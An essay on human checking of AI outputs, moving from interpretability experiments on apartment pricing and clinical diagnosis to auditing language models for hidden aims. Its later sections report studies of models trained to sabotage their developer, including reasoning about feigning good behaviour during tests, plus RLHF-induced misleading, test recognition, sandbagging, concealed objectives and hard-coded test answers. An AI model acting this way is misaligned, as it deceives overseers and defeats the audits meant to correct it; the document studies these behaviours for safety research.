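In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 online workers to estimate apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. The model was simple enough to work out on a calculator. One version used two facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount, and another used eight. Some participants saw the numbers in the model's formula and others saw only the predicted price, which was the same either way.

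In the first experiment, participants practised on ten New York apartments, learning the true price of each, and then priced 12 more. The last two, a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom with three, were meant to test whether participants would catch the model's errors. The model didn't factor in the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms in the invented apartment and priced it far too high.

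People who saw the two-fact version were the best at predicting the model's prices, so they had understood it. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price than those who couldn't. That apartment was invented and has no true price, so it is hard to measure how wrong their estimates were. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, people who saw the workings made larger errors than those who didn't, and people with no model were more accurate than any group that had one.

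The result held when prices were scaled down to typical American levels. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the model's workings again led people to correct it less. Participants who saw the warning corrected the model more on average, and seeing its workings made no detectable difference to them.

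Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In a pilot study, people who had used the two-fact version gave estimates close to its predictions even before seeing its prediction for that apartment, perhaps because they had learned to price apartments the way it did. A checker who has learned a model's method may be more likely to share its mistakes.

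The participants were not property experts, and they were paid the same however well they did. A professional valuer might have noticed the third bathroom at once. The warning was also unrealistically good, because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. Real software would have to detect unusual cases itself, and it would miss some.

### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Jabbour and co-authors (2023) tested professionals. As Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from real case descriptions. For some patients they had advice from a reasonably accurate model. For others, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example by training it to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or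 over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

| Advice | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heatmaps raised it by about two points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, or the gain could be due to chance, but even a 7.2-point gain would not offset the drop caused by the biased model.

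For patients over 80, a heatmap might highlight areas of low bone density. To see the fault, a clinician had to notice that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, and perhaps also guess that the model was using it as a sign of age. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be biased by patient demographics.

A written rule such as "if the patient is 80 or older, predict pneumonia" would have been much easier to question. The experiment therefore supports Rudin's criticism of saliency maps but does not test the interpretable models she would use instead. The apartment experiments did test an interpretable model, so their results are harder to reconcile with her position.

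### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that accounts for both results. It argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning faithfully.

Their main example is a maze. An AI model has to determine whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers "yes". A person who sees only that answer can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. But if the model also draws its path, she can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right, whatever method the model used to find it. The path is a certificate, like the pair of numbers that proves a common divisor is the greatest.

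Checking the line can only confirm that there is a way out. If the line crosses a wall, the model hasn't proved its answer, but there may still be another way out. If the model answers "no", it has no path to draw.

A small change to the question also removes most of the benefit. If the maze has three exits and the person wants to know which is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this, but the person would still have to trust that each path is the shortest.

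Highlighting the text behind a model's answer can help people check the answer in one task but not in another. If a model gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, the reader doesn't need to check further. If it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader may be reassured even though the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights may show exactly what influenced the model without showing whether the label is right.

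When people can verify the answer, the gain can be large. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy and $h$ the person's accuracy alone. If she can always tell when the AI is right, and solves the problem herself when it is wrong, their accuracy together is

$$a+(1-a)h$$

If both are right 80% of the time, together they reach 96%. This assumes that she is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is optimistic if the same cases are hard for both. The formula for residual error gives the same result with a detection rate of 100%, a repair rate of $h$ and no spoiled answers.

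Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification, and by whether the person and the AI together beat either one alone:

| Explanation allowed verification | Together they beat either alone | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | Unclear | 3 |
| No | No | 21 |

The five successes involved mazes and various kinds of question answering. The failures included predicting reoffending, choosing treatments for sepsis, spotting fake reviews and pricing apartments. In the three unclear cases, people who saw explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level.

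The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see each study's results when they judged whether its explanations allowed verification. The tasks also differ in many other ways. Requiring a person and a model together to be more accurate than either alone is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help people catch many more errors and still leave them less accurate than a very good model.

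Their theory also seems too strict about the apartments. Although the bathroom figure could not confirm that a price was right, it could have shown that one was wrong, because anyone who thought about it would doubt that a third bathroom adds $350,000 to a one-bedroom apartment. Yet seeing the figure made participants less likely to reject the price.

### When checking is worth the effort

The maze result comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people often accept wrong answers because checking takes more effort than it seems worth, and that explanations reduce this only if they make checking easier. In five experiments, 731 people chose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a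 wall.

Drawing the path did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong answers less often when the path was drawn. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a path through it, so the drawing saves them little effort.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the same path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", beside the maze. The list contained all the information in the drawing, but people who had it accepted about as many wrong answers as people who had no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted no wrong answers, but only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero. Software that can tell where a path crosses a wall could also reject the path automatically, much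 as a program can reject a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent, because the higher reward justified more time spent checking. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, catching and fixing every error earns an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the high rate and 0.2 cents at the low one. The researchers usually paid participants $4 for 20 minutes, so 10 cents is worth roughly 30 seconds of checking and 0.2 cents less than one second.

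These results suggest that overreliance is partly a reasonable response to the effort of checking. A hospital could therefore reduce it by making checks quicker or setting aside time for them. But the mazes needed no expertise, and every wrong path contained a visible mistake. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had no such mistake to find. More time with the heatmap might have shown them that the model was unreliable, but they would still have had to make the diagnosis themselves.

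### Better scores without better checking

Reviews of many experiments usually report how often people reach the right answer, which is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors they catch. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 85% of its correct answers and fix half of its wrong ones, so 78% of their final answers are correct. Explanations make them trust the model more, so they accept 95% of its correct answers but fix only 30% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 82%, although they catch fewer errors.

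Explanations add little even to overall accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles and found that people did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with AI advice alone. Studies with weaker safeguards against bias tended to report larger gains. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the important factors, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

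Medical studies have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted parts of the image. The additional gain from highlighting could be due to chance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in that study was correct, so the study can't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

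Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people catch errors. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training answered questions about radiology reports. Sometimes, when both they and the AI had been wrong, they switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's answer. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own judgement.

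Feedback may help people use explanations well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 comparisons and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations did not change this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind those comparisons and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case.

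When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range includes no benefit. No study varied the feedback itself, so something else about those ten studies might explain the difference.

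If feedback is what matters, explanations will be least useful where people learn the outcome late or never, as often happens with mammograms and bail decisions. Feedback on ordinary cases may not be enough to help people catch errors in unusual ones. Participants in the first apartment experiment learned the true price of all ten practice apartments, but those had typical layouts, so participants could not learn from them how a third bathroom affects the price.

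### Finding faults that affect many cases

Most of these experiments test whether an explanation helps a person looking at one output make a better decision, and many use post-hoc explanations. A defender of interpretable models can answer that developers benefit more than users, because developers can look for a fault that recurs across cases and remove it. Fok and Weld exclude debugging and auditing from their claim and think explanations may be better suited to that work.

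In the apartment experiments, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the bathroom fault by reading the model's numbers, then designed the trap apartments around it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants saw the same $350,000 figure and did worse because of it, but they were trying to price an apartment rather than looking for a weakness in the model, as the researchers were.

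*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a better-known case from medicine, a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the project's models consisted of readable rules, and one rule linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

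The rule therefore matched the records, so it would have passed validation on them. If a hospital had used the model to choose whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. The project's neural network was more accurate than its simpler models, but the team decided not to use it on patients because it had learned from the same records and nobody could tell what similar patterns it might contain.

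A doctor might have overruled a low score for a patient with asthma, but doctors would have had to do so for every such patient. If a fault like this caused 200 errors and doctors caught 40% of them, they would miss 120. A developer who found the fault once could prevent all 200.

These cases show that inspection can find serious faults, but not how often it does. A developer may accept a strange rule because she can think of a plausible reason for it. She also needs someone who knows the subject, since the asthma rule looks wrong only to a person who knows how asthma affects the lungs.

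Developers can also look for such faults in a black box by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. This takes seconds and requires no access to the model's reasoning, but someone first has to suspect that the model handles asthma wrongly. The team found the rule in the readable model without having to guess what to test.

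## Testing AI models for hidden aims

Doctors could reject the asthma rule as soon as they read it, but a large language model contains billions of numbers and no readable rules. Its developers often need to know why it gave an answer, as well as whether the answer is right, because the reason affects what the model will do in untested situations.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage the work of its developer, Anthropic. In one test, a supposed employee ordered one of these models to release another AI model without authorisation. It correctly refused, and a reviewer who saw only the refusal would have approved it. But it had written in its reasoning that if the order was a test, refusing "might build trust and give me more autonomy later for actual sabotage".

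### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of uses, and testers try it on $n$ cases drawn independently and at random from those uses. As with software tests, the chance that they see no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\text{gives}\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

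After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need three million tests without a failure, and someone would have to judge every output.

The bound applies only to situations like the ones tested. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. Tests with other users would miss this, however many were run. If those researchers sent one message in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 messages would have a 74% chance of including none of theirs. The overall failure rate would still be below the 0.1% limit, but all the failures would affect the same few people.

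### Training on human approval

Developers usually train chat models partly on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to get higher predicted ratings. If the raters miss an error, the training rewards the language model for making it.

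In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

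| Task and source of the training reward | All judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were correct only slightly more often. In the formula for residual error, training left the model's error rate $e$ about the same and lowered the detection rate $d$. With the first reading reward, people did worse than chance.

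Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the programming students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

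This can happen even if the model has no aim of deceiving people, because training favours whatever gets approved, including errors that people can't see. But the time limits were tight, and both models were small by today's standards. The programming reward also came from the two simplest tests for each problem, a choice the researchers made to imitate how people check code. A larger model may make fewer but more convincing errors, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be greater.

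### Models that recognise tests

Good behavior in tests is also less informative if the model can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 746 interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the purpose of the interaction was to get a useful output or to evaluate a model.

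The models ranked tests above real interactions with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The scores also partly depend on writing style. Every model rated interactions written by Claude as more like real use, and which model had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of the real interactions.

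Models sometimes write, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

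A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. In several studies that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A model may behave better in a test because testers are judging it, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. In either case, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in real use, so the $3/n$ bound no longer applies there.

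### The hidden-objective experiment

If outputs don't reveal why a model behaves as it does, auditors can try to look inside it. AI researchers call this "interpretability", but they usually mean studying a black box after training. The result is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to one of Rudin's interpretable models, and like a post-hoc explanation, it can misdescribe the model. Rudin prefers using an interpretable model instead of a black box, but nobody has yet built one that can converse or write programs as well as these black boxes.

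Researchers can test auditing methods by planting an aim in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such a test. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in RLHF, partly by using documents that described this behaviour, and then trained it not to reveal the aim.

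Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, and interpretability tools helped at least some of those three. The paper also describes ways to question the model without access to its internals. For example, an auditor can have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal information it has learned to withhold when answering.

Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered. The teams may have differed in skill, and none could try again once it knew the answer. Anthropic got around this in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* by giving the challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Single agents found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often became fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used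 this challenge to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

The agents depended on interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning. The training data was probably more revealing than usual, because documents describing the behaviour had helped to plant the objective. A search could therefore find text that came close to stating the objective outright. If an aim arose by accident, there might be no such document, although the data could still contain examples that had encouraged it. An outside auditor may not have access to the training data.

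Looking at a model's internals can provide evidence of a hidden aim even without the training data. Anthropic later reproduced the hidden-objective model with Llama, an openly available model from Meta. Simple methods that used only the reproduced model's inputs and outputs failed to uncover the objective. But the researchers found that a feature related to reinforcement learning was active in some responses. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. This feature is a useful clue to an objective about training rewards, but an auditor would have to pick it out from many others and work out what it meant.

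### Audits of other planted behaviours

AuditBench measures how much such clues help across a wider range of behaviours. It has 56 models, covering 14 planted behaviours in four versions each. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. The versions differ in whether researchers trained the behaviour using documents or example conversations, and in how they trained the model not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

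The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model. The tool used another AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

Tools that used the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool added more than about two percentage points to what the agent achieved by chatting.

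The agent sometimes had good internal evidence but failed to use it. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. One tool found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. This result fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, since the agent got a hint from the features about where to look but not what to verify. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable one might have done better.

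Audits can work well when a model does not conceal what it is doing. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to do so. Anthropic's auditing software ran about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman then had two hours to judge which of five models were saboteurs. He correctly identified the three saboteurs and the two harmless models.

The software's report exposed only one of the three models. The software had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its overall summary left those conversations out, and averaging obscured their high scores. Bowman found the two models by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. So a person checking outputs can uncover a bad aim if it is visible in the outputs and they read the right ones.

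A game at the UK AI Security Institute produced a much worse result. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform on tests of their abilities, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. Another team had to tell these models from harmless ones with odd habits. The second team classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could also train them. Software that checked the models' internal activity for signs of deception flagged one underperforming model, but it also raised false alarms about harmless ones.

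Training each underperforming model on a single correct answer to the test restored its full performance. A developer can therefore remove this problem without first detecting it, but only on tasks where somebody knows a correct answer. The training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming.

### Amodei and Nanda on looking inside

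Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to see inside their models before the models become much more powerful. He compares questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you can't rely on it. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

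Amodei bet that interpretability would make such a scan possible within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the scan could come too late. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that was still only about 3% of the billion or more concepts that he thought even a small model might contain.

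Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither looking inside a model nor testing its outputs is likely to make superintelligent AI reliably safe without a major breakthrough. He considers a safeguard highly reliable if it has something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

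For Nanda, the main difficulty is proving a negative. Researchers may find the part of a network that produces a deceptive answer, but if they find nothing, they can't be sure they haven't missed it. Models also store many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, and the tools that separate them introduce errors. One reader replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Nanda doubts this is feasible and points out that people could still have missed something in the part they think they understand.

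Another reader defends the use of internals, arguing that AI companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into the outputs of experimental models. The outputs of commercial models may therefore reveal less about their aims, which would make internals more useful, relative to outputs, than they appear in experiments like AuditBench. Nanda accepts that training can make outputs less revealing, but thinks some tests could still work, such as asking many copies of a model the same questions and looking for inconsistencies.

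Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. A scan that found nine out of ten problems would meet Anthropic's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard. Nanda also wants developers to use interpretability alongside other methods, because it may catch problems that the others miss. Two methods that each miss half of all hidden aims would together miss a quarter if their misses are unrelated, but still half if they fail on the same models.

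By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to understand models completely and turned to work it could test on current models, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He also told 80,000 Hours that he is a convert to probes, simple detectors trained to recognise a particular signal in a model's internal activity.

### What an inspection can certify

Current tools can help show that a model has a particular fault. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Anyone can check a specific suspicion like this against the model's outputs, even if the tool described the model's internals badly.

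The tools cannot certify that a model has no hidden aim. Nor can a proof assistant, because nobody has a formal statement of "no hidden aims" for its kernel to check. A clean audit can only make one less likely. If the chance of a hidden aim was $\pi$ beforehand, and the audit finds a share $d$ of such aims and never raises a false alarm, the chance afterwards is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

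Suppose there is a 10% chance before the audit that a model has a hidden aim. With AuditBench's best overall success rate of 58%, an audit that finds nothing lowers that chance to 4.5%. With the 22% average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. Both success rates are generous, because the auditing agent was allowed ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behaviour.

A method that detects planted faults may also miss faults that arise in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had detected faulty programs almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) in a model deliberately trained to write them. Even an improved version did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to write convincing but wrong programs through RLHF. The probe may have failed because nothing inside their model marked those programs as wrong.

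Developers could make their audits more informative by including models with planted faults and publishing how many the auditors found, as a radiotherapy department can plant errors in contours. They should also include harmless models to measure false alarms, and train the test models by several methods, since results on one kind of model often don't carry over to another. The detection rate would still apply only to the kinds of fault someone had thought to plant.
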